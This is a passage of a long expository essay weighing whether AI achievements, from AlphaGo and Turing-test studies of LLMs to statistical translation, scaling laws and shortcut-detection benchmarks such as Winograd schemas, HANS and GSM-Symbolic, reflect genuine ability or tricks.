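Nineteen years later, in March 2016, the London company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. DeepMind first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The network then played earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves from games it had won. A second network learned from these games to estimate who would win from a position. During play, AlphaGo searched ahead, using a network trained on human games to choose which moves to consider and the second network to help judge the resulting positions.

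AlphaGo's programmers coded the rules of Go, the search and the training procedure, but not what makes a position good. Deep Blue's team had done that for chess, using 8,000 features. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. It had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, but its search favored the move, and AlphaGo won the game.

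Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculates probabilities, and that this move changed his mind. Kasparov also changed his view. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he had dismissed Deep Blue as intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. In 2018 he admired the chess of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned by playing itself, without studying human games. He wrote that programs usually reflect their programmers' prejudices, but that AlphaZero had programmed itself. Both men had believed that a machine's skill is its programmer's, and AlphaGo is strong evidence against that, since nobody at DeepMind could play as well as it did.

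Marcus argued that DeepMind had built more into AlphaGo than it admitted, including the search procedure and the symmetries of the board. He and other skeptics also objected that success at Go did not show that the method would work in the open-ended world, and AlphaGo's wins did not settle that question. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each.

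In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source successor to AlphaGo that plays better than any person. The program learned to win more than 97% of its games by surrounding large ring-shaped groups of stones, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, then used the same plan to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Human experts see this threat easily, which suggests that KataGo had learned something less general than the human idea of a surrounded group.

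Some skeptics could still fairly dismiss Go as only a board game. McDermott had called narrowness the problem in 1997, and AlphaGo was narrow. Skeptics who had objected only to brute force had less reason to do so, because AlphaGo selected which moves to examine, as McCarthy had asked. In an earlier match, it had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

### The Turing test

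LLMs brought the contest back to conversation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had participants chat for five minutes with one partner, human or machine. The participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. A weakness of this design is that a judge can call everyone human.

In a further experiment, first reported in 2025, each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analyzed 1,023 such games with students and paid online participants. Some models received background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

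| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A machine that judges can't tell from a person should score about 50%, so GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed more human than the real people did. Turing made a less demanding forecast, that by 2000 an average questioner would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, when judges were right 64% of the time. ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points with the online participants.

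ELIZA also did about as well as the far more capable GPT-4o, so the test can't be ranking machines by intelligence. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and most often cited writing style to explain their verdicts. A partner's not knowing something was one of the better clues that the partner was human. Clay's judges had reasoned the same way in 1991 and mistaken her for a machine.

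Jones and Bergen considered whether the models had won by stylistic tricks. They answered that tricks alone can't be enough, because a model has to seem more human than the person it is competing against. But if judges decide by style, a model with the right style can beat a person without it. Jones and Bergen themselves wondered whether the humans would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

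They concluded that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Block and Shieber had said long before that fooling people was a poor test, so this criticism did not begin only after a machine had passed. In the transcripts, judges asked about daily life and feelings much more often than about the mathematics and chess Turing had imagined.

The result held up in longer conversations. In 15-minute games with the same persona, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%. The models' need for a persona remained a weakness. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

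Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finnish. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that the human players received and had it write its own prompt. They added only a rule about the length of its answers. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could still be as high as two in three. But the result suggests that a model no longer needs a person to tell it how to seem human. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

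An earlier test with rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, gives a little support to Denning's argument that some knowledge comes only through the body. The model knew climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's games, by contrast, asking about human experiences was one of the judges' least effective strategies. Those judges were not specialists, and a model can answer general questions about being in love by drawing on the many things people have written about it. The climbers could ask about something they knew first-hand and fewer people have described.

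## Hand-written rules, statistics and scale: which methods worked

A contest tests one program on a few occasions. The long record of rival research methods is another kind of evidence, because a method that is only a trick should fail on harder or unfamiliar problems. In language research, the main rival methods were rules that linguists wrote by hand and statistics that computers gathered from text.

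### The charge changes sides

Early critics such as Weizenbaum and Dreyfus had mostly attacked programs made of hand-written rules. In 1969 John Pierce, the engineer who had chaired ALPAC, attacked researchers who tried to recognize speech by matching patterns. Church (2007) recounts in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that Pierce called this "artful deception", which was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science", and gave ELIZA as his example.

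By the 1980s, people trained in the symbolic tradition were making similar complaints about statistics. Bob Moore, who had learned to analyze language with formal grammars, heard a talk in 1984 in which Frederick Jelinek, the head of IBM's speech group, proposed to predict each word from the few words before it. Moore recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he was sure this could not be useful. In 1988 the IBM group submitted its first translation results to a conference on computational linguistics. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) reprints part of the anonymous rejection, including the sentence "The crude force of computers is not science." In that part, the reviewer did not mention how good the translations were.

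### Predicting a word from counts

IBM began its speech research in 1972, partly because it feared that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. The engineers had the computer choose the sentence *W* with the highest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

where *A* is the recorded sound. P(*A* | *W*) is the probability of that sound if someone says *W*, and P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say *W* at all. A linguist on the team offered to supply P(*W*) with "a little grammar", but never did. The group counted sequences of three words instead.

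Suppose a text of 400,000 words contains "glass of" 20 times, and "water" comes next in 9 of them. The estimated probability of "water" after "glass of" is 9/20, or 0.45. If "glass of kefir" never occurs, the same method gives "kefir" a probability of zero, and the program could never print it, however clearly the speaker said it. IBM's solution was to mix in the counts for shorter sequences. Let "of" occur 10,000 times, twice before "kefir", and let "kefir" occur 4 times in all. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "kefir" is

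0.6 × 0/20 + 0.3 × 2/10,000 + 0.1 × 4/400,000 = 0.000061

This is small, but a clear recording can outweigh it. The problem is very common. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, counted about 75 million different three-word sequences in IBM's training text, and 71% of them occurred only once.

The IBM engineers did not think this was how language works. Jelinek recalls that they were "sure" a grammatical approach would do better. They paid people in Lancaster to mark up the grammar of English sentences for a program to learn from. They also tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words, which did not help.

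### Translation

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. It treated a French sentence as an English one that had come out in French, and had the computer search for the most likely English original. The training data were mostly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, 2.2 million pairs of English and French sentences. At the start of training, the computer treated every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. Repeated passes through the pairs raised the probabilities of the correct translations.

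In a 1993 US government test, IBM's program Candide scored higher than Systran, a leading rule-based system, for fluency (0.580 to 0.540) but lower for adequacy, meaning how much of the original meaning survived (0.670 to 0.743). A skeptic would expect a trick to produce better English that conveyed less, but Candide's adequacy score had risen from 0.575 a year earlier, and the gap with Systran was closing.

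By 2005 the ranking had reversed. The US standards institute NIST scored machine translations of news articles by how many word sequences they shared with human translations. Google's statistical system scored 0.5131 for Arabic and 0.3531 for Chinese, while Systran scored 0.1079 and 0.1471 (NIST, 2005). Counting shared sequences may favor systems built from such sequences, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) reports that its system then needed 1,000 machines and 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences, but a year later took less than a second per sentence. By October 2007 Google had replaced the Systran software on its website, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011).

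This history is evidence against the claim about scope. One formula worked for speech and translation, and engineers could extend it to another language by collecting more text, while rules written for Russian are little help with Arabic. The claim about method is harder to judge. A statistical system can avoid a mistake like the "cages of different fabrics" in ALPAC's report without using any knowledge of biology, because "cells of different tissues" is more common in English. That is a shortcut if translation is supposed to test that knowledge.

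Church had helped to start the statistical revival, but he warned in 2007 that his generation had been picking "low hanging fruit". In his example, which came from customer comments collected by the telephone company AT&T, an expression like "Mickey Mouse" was good news for AT&T if it described a competitor and bad news if it described AT&T. A program that only adds up a weight for each word can't capture this, for the same reason that a perceptron can't compute XOR. Church wondered whether the 2010s would bring a return to rules. He was right that researchers would need more than word counts, but they turned to larger neural networks rather than rules. Google's translation service switched to one in 2016.

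### Chomsky and Norvig

The linguist Noam Chomsky had been objecting to word statistics since 1957. He pointed out that a model which looks back a fixed number of words can't capture English grammar. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she", but a speaker can always add enough "ever"s to put "she" beyond the model's range. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig, then at Google, accepted this argument but answered that it applies only to models of that kind. An LLM can look back over many thousands of words.

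Another of Chomsky's arguments failed when tested. He wrote that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in an English speaker's experience, yet only the first is grammatical. In 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text and found that it gave the grammatical version a probability 200,000 times higher. Norvig then trained a cruder model on books published between 1800 and 1954, which could not have contained Chomsky's sentence, and the grammatical version was still about 10,000 times more probable.

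At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky objected more broadly that the field had a novel idea of success, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In his view, a model could predict what people say without explaining anything about language. Norvig replied that accurate prediction is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He added that listeners have to guess what a speaker meant from noisy and ambiguous sounds, so understanding speech is a problem of probability.

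One of Norvig's own examples helps Chomsky's case, because it shows that two models can predict equally well when only one gives insight. If *n* Supreme Court justices all shake hands with each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices makes the same predictions, but only the formula gives the answer if Congress adds a tenth.

Chomsky's complaint, though, is mainly about what linguists should try to produce. It doesn't show that a program can't use English, since English speakers aren't theories of English either. The complaint applies to AI only with a further claim, which Chomsky and two colleagues made in the New York Times in 2023, that programs like ChatGPT learn possible human languages no more easily than impossible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on versions altered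 by unnatural rules, such as shuffling the words. The models learned real English more easily than the altered versions, though the difference was small for some of them.

### Pearl's three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that the achievements of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "amount to just curve fitting". His reason was a distinction between three levels of question, which he set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives these examples:

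- **Association:** What does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- **Intervention:** If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache?
- **Counterfactuals:** Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Questions on one level can't, in general, be answered with data from a lower one. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one, and you can't learn that from a record of readings and storms alone. Even experiments don't settle counterfactuals. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients given aspirin recover, and so do half of those given a dummy pill. The aspirin may have made no difference to anyone. Or it may cure half of all patients and stop the other half from recovering when they otherwise would have. The trial results would be the same in both cases.

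The mathematics is sound, but it limits LLMs only if their training text is like a record of barometer readings. Pearl gave up that assumption in 2023. He told his co-author Dana Mackenzie that he had not considered that text might contain causal information, since books describe experiments and explain causes. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) reports that ChatGPT gave Pearl an "A+ answer" about a firing squad after some prompting. It explained that the prisoner would have died even if one soldier had held his fire, because the other would still have shot. Pearl still thought ChatGPT had no causal model and would have to start again on an inoculation problem with the same structure.

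Some researchers still hold the older position. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes virtually all current LLMs as "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". The proof doesn't apply to a system that reads reports of experiments, or to one that intervenes by changing a line of a program and running it again. Pearl's remark about inoculation is a better challenge because people can test it. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 92% of one set of counterfactual questions correctly, though some questions may have resembled its training text.

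### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method that makes better use of cheaper computing overtakes their approach. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. He thought two methods, search and learning, could grow without limit.

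Speech and Go fit the lesson well. Chess fits less well, because Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge its team had coded by hand. In vision, Sutton conceded that modern networks still have some built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. Convolution reflects a human assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, remarking that Sutton's argument appealed to newcomers who would rather add computing power than design specialized structures.

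Search and learning spread to other fields, while hand-coded knowledge about king safety is useless outside chess. "Brute force" therefore proved to be the more general approach, although Sutton recalls that the chess researchers who lost to it said it was not a general strategy.

### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve with size. Their measure was the loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. When neither data nor computing was in short supply, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters followed a power law:

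*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

where *N*₀ is a constant. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever the starting size. The improvement is steady but expensive, since halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large. Similar laws held for data and computing.

Researchers can use these laws to make accurate forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But the laws summarize measurements, and later measurements have changed them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same amount of computing but much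 less text. Their formula also includes a minimum loss that no amount of scale removes, because nobody can predict every next word.

Researchers can't tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. A model might lower its loss slightly by learning more surnames or by learning arithmetic. The laws therefore gave companies good reason to expect larger models to predict better, but the claim that better prediction would lead to general intelligence needed a separate argument.

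### Marcus in 2018 and 2022

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He stated most of them as true "thus far", and wanted researchers to supplement the method rather than abandon it. They have held up unevenly:

1. It needs too much data. LLMs can now pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on far more words than a child hears.
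2. Its skills don't transfer. Marcus cited a program that played the video game Breakout and failed when researchers moved the paddle. This is much less true of LLMs, which handle many tasks that nobody trained them for separately.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as clauses within clauses. LLMs now cope well with nested sentences and computer code.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. Marcus's example was telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", which is now easy for LLMs.
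5. It isn't transparent. Researchers can trace parts of what a network computes, but they still can't fully explain most answers.
6. It is hard to combine with prior knowledge. Users can now supply knowledge as text, with no guarantee that the model will apply it.
7. It can't inherently tell causes from correlations. Pearl's change of mind weakens this point for models trained on text.
8. It presumes a stable world. A model's training still stops at some date, and web searches only partly make up for that.
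9. Its answers are not fully trustworthy. This remains true. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* recalls a lawyer who filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, and newer models still make things up, though less often.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another. This is still a common complaint among developers.

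In March 2022 Marcus went further in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them. His warning about the laws was reasonable, but deep learning did not hit a wall. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and the models that followed were far more capable. This was partly because they were larger, but from 2024 developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a computer can check, and let models work through a problem at length before answering.

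He also argued that deep learning suited only tasks where errors matter little. He cited the 2016 claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hospitals still employ radiologists, so Marcus was right to doubt that forecast. But many people now use LLMs for work where errors matter a lot, such as programming, and manage the risk by testing the results. His third complaint, that language models produce convincing falsehoods, is still valid. Finally, he said that AI needed hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, and cited a 2021 competition in the video game NetHack, in which the best symbolic program scored about three times as much as the best neural one.

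### Is narrow success a first step?

Dreyfus had said that climbing a tree is not progress toward reaching the moon, and Mitchell (2021) made the same point about later systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. People had called Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 first steps toward general intelligence, but Mitchell argued that a striking success at one task does not necessarily bring general intelligence any closer. Mitchell also argued that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, because we are unaware of how much complex work our minds do when we walk down a crowded sidewalk.

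Mitchell was right about Deep Blue and Watson. IBM lost billions of dollars trying to build a health-care business on Watson's victory, according to Communications of the ACM. But GPT-3's successors, which developers also trained first to predict text, can write software, solve advanced mathematics problems and interpret images. Her argument shows that nobody was justified in assuming this in advance, but it gave no way to tell which of the three systems would lead to further advances. A useful sign may have been that GPT-3 could already attempt many tasks with no new programming.

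### LeCun's case against LLMs

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is skeptical of LLMs but not of machine intelligence. He has argued that an LLM is bound to go wrong in long answers because it produces one word at a time. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer stays on course only 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that a model never corrects an error. Current models often do, and they write correct programs much longer than 1,000 words.

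LeCun's argument about data is stronger. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that her eyes send her brain about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest LLMs. He concludes that text leaves out most of what children learn about the physical world. Bytes are a crude measure, since most of what a child sees in one second resembles what she saw in the last. Still, the argument is a reason to expect LLMs to be weaker at handling objects than at mathematics or programming.

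LeCun's alternative, described in a 2022 paper, is a system that would learn a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change, largely from video. It would predict an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. It would then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

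He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that pursues this idea. In November 2026 the speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini noted that leading proponents of world models consider LLMs a dead end on the road to real intelligence. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), he himself calls LLMs "one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing", but expects other kinds of models to replace them eventually. Sutton also doubts LLMs, although many people cite his essay in support of them. He said in a 2025 interview that they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. These are predictions about which method will reach general intelligence, and none of the three men thinks that machines can't have it.

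### Do tools vindicate the hybrids?

Many current systems combine an LLM with a search engine, a program that runs code, or a proof checker, which verifies every step of a mathematical proof by fixed logical rules. Marcus argued in 2025 that such systems had vindicated his call for hybrids. He has a point, since a proof checker is symbolic AI in the traditional sense and gives a guarantee that no neural network can. While experimenting with programs that plan trips, Pieraccini found that a few lines of ordinary code could check whether a date falls within a range more cheaply and accurately than an LLM.

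Hybrids are also older than the dispute over LLMs. AlphaGo combined networks with search, and even Candide relied on hand-written steps. One of these steps reordered English phrases in the training text, such as "my aunt's pen", to make them more like the French.

But using symbolic tools doesn't show that neural networks need them, just as using a calculator doesn't show that a person can't think without one. Marcus would need cases where networks fail without symbolic parts, and some apparent cases haven't lasted. In 2024, DeepMind systems that relied on symbolic methods, including the proof checker Lean, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A year later, LLMs from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

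The tools also differ from the hand-written rules that statistical methods outperformed. Systran's rules contained linguists' knowledge of how to translate. A proof checker contains the rules of logic but no guidance on which step to try next, so the LLM has to learn that from data. This division of labor fits Sutton's view about as well as it fits Marcus's.

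## Controlled tests for shortcuts

A method's success on many problems doesn't show how it gets any particular answer right. To test directly whether it relies on a shortcut, researchers remove a suspected cue but keep the task the same.

### Clever Hans

The best-known experiment of this kind was on Clever Hans, a German horse who became famous in 1904 for solving arithmetic problems, reading clocks and identifying composers by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave to AI researchers in 2025, recounts that people first suspected his trainer of giving him the answers. But Hans also did well when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

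In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how the horse Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In Pfungst's tests, Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer and when he could not see the questioner's face, though the arithmetic was no harder than before. Hans had been watching for a slight change in the questioner's expression when his taps reached the right number. The questioners did not know they were signaling, and Pfungst could not suppress his own signals even when he tried.

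Sending the trainer away had also been a controlled test, but it removed the wrong cue. Passing such a test shows only that a system doesn't need the missing cue, while a failure shows that it relied on the cue if removing it didn't make the task harder in some other way. If Pfungst had hidden the questioner by putting a sack over the horse's head, Hans might have failed because he was frightened.

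### Levesque's crocodile

Levesque argued in 2009 that no trick could produce good conversation. In a 2013 lecture, he turned to tricks that produce good answers to single questions. The published version, *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque 2014), considered what to conclude when "cheap tricks" imitate intelligent behavior well. Levesque rejected both the idea that intelligence is just a bag of tricks and the idea that behavior is too weak a standard. He thought AI researchers should study what intelligent behavior depends on.

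Levesque's example was "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?", which Marcus turned into the question about the alligator. Hardly anyone has written about crocodiles in steeplechases, so a program can't look up the answer. A person can work out that a crocodile's legs are too short to clear the hedges. But a program can also get it right by answering "no" whenever it finds no record of something happening. Levesque exposed this trick by asking about a gazelle instead. There is no record of a gazelle running a steeplechase either, so the program would say "no" again, though a gazelle could probably jump the hedges.

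### The Winograd schema

Levesque had already proposed a type of question meant to resist such tricks, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. He called it the Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who wrote the program about toy blocks. In "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam," people know that "it" is the table, because Styrofoam is weak. If the last word is "steel", "it" is the ball. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one version right and the other wrong. Levesque also suggested replacing "Styrofoam" with an invented word, "XYZZY", and telling the program facts about this material, such as that it is mostly air. The program could not have learned from text which words usually appear near "XYZZY".

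Each question has two possible answers, so a program that guesses will get about half of them right. Levesque therefore proposed a scoring rule with a penalty for errors:

max(0, *N* − *k* × wrong) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of questions and *k* is the penalty per error. With 25 questions and a penalty of 5, two errors give (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6, and five errors give 0. Someone who guesses has about one chance in 2,200 of making fewer than five errors. The rule also lowers people's scores sharply. David Bender found in 2015 that people answered 92% of such questions correctly, which would mean two errors in 25 and a score of 0.6.

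Four programs entered a contest in 2016. The best answered 58% of the 60 questions correctly, and the pass mark was 90%. Marcus (2017) wrote in *Am I Human?* that combining language with knowledge of materials, as the Styrofoam sentence requires, was still "far out of reach for machines". A program passed about two years later. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 similar problems, called WinoGrande, and trained a language model on them. The model then answered 90.1% of the 273 original questions correctly.

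Davis and Morgenstern reviewed the outcome with three colleagues in a 2023 article, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that programs had beaten the test, but not that the programs had acquired common sense, and concluded that the questions tested common sense less well than they had hoped. This was a change from their criterion in 2012, when they and Levesque wrote that anything that answered such questions correctly was very probably doing what we would call thinking in a person.

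They needed evidence of a shortcut to justify the change, and they had some. In one question, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to "get it repaired". A program can choose the roof just because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of the 273 questions could be answered from associations like this. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so such associations can't explain a score of 90%. WinoGrande is better evidence because Sakaguchi's team had removed the problems that a simple statistical classifier could solve. On those that remained, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%.

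Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports that models now sometimes do better than people on tests such as WinoGrande. It quotes Mitchell's objection that surpassing humans on a test "named after a general ability" is not the same as surpassing them on that ability. She is right, but the objection also applies when a model fails a test. If passing WinoGrande doesn't show common sense, the low scores of 2016 were weak evidence that machines lacked it.

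### Half a problem, and HANS

Some shortcuts come from the habits of the people who write test questions. In natural-language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build a large collection of these problems, researchers showed paid workers photo captions, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and asked them to write one sentence of each kind for each caption.

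In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the second sentence of each pair. This should have made the task impossible, because whether the second sentence follows depends on the first. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 34% of the time, but the classifier was right 67% of the time, and 53% on another collection. Workers had often used "nobody" or "no" to write a contradiction, and a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", to write a sentence that followed from the first.

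Gururangan and colleagues then tested leading models, which read both sentences, on only the problems this classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from about 86% to about 73%. The models had therefore relied partly on the workers' habits, though they still did far better than chance when those habits were no help.

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested a different shortcut. They suspected that models judged that one sentence followed from another whenever it reused the same words. This usually works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They built a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the shortcut was right half the time, and called it HANS, an acronym that is also the horse's name. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on the ordinary inference test. On HANS it was almost always right when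 the shortcut gave the correct answer, but when the shortcut failed it was right less than a fifth of the time, much worse than random guessing.

This is very clear evidence for the claim about method, but it concerns only one trained model. McCoy, Linzen and Junghyun Min later trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, with only random differences in the training. The copies' ordinary scores were nearly identical, but their accuracy on HANS problems that swapped the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. Copies with similar ordinary scores had learned very different things, so a skeptic who tested only one could have reached the wrong conclusion about the rest. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had also found that models improved greatly after training on examples like those in HANS, so the fault lay partly in the training data.

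### Five small kiwis

By 2024 the best LLMs could solve nearly all the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Since the problems were on the internet, the models might have learned the answers in training. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple therefore created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of the problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though the best lost very little. These drops are weak evidence of memorization, because new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

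Apple's other, more revealing change was to add details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, fell from about 95% to about 77%.

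The models seem to have relied on the fact that nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. Children learn this too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. 76 of them calculated an age from the numbers. We wouldn't conclude that those children couldn't reason or add. They had assumed that a teacher's question has an answer. When people fail a test in the same way as a model, the failure can't show that the model lacks something all people have. Both may be using the same shortcut, and the model's failure still matters to anyone who plans to rely on its answers. The Apple study did not test people on the kiwi problem, so we can't tell how many would have subtracted five.

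The kiwi problem has become too famous to be a good test of current models, because a model that answers 190 may have been trained on an article about it.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and the rules forbid leaving certain people together.

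Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times. On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed every time on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models always failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way. That is a natural reading, because the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with five disks also works with ten.

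Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude with most of the writing. He objected that the study had failed models for not solving river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. He also objected that, at about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) a move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for much more than 12 disks. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

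The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The objection about length is weaker, because most models collapsed before nine disks, and Lawsen acknowledged that this was well below the limit. His test, which asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, doesn't show that the models reasoned, because writing one is a standard exercise in programming courses and they could have memorized it.

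Later experiments partly supported each side. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages, but could get more than 100 pairs across in solvable river-crossing puzzles. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had an LLM solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave it the rule for choosing the next move, asked for one move at a time and settled each move by a vote among repeated answers. This shows that errors need not accumulate over a long task, though it doesn't show that the model could have found the rule.

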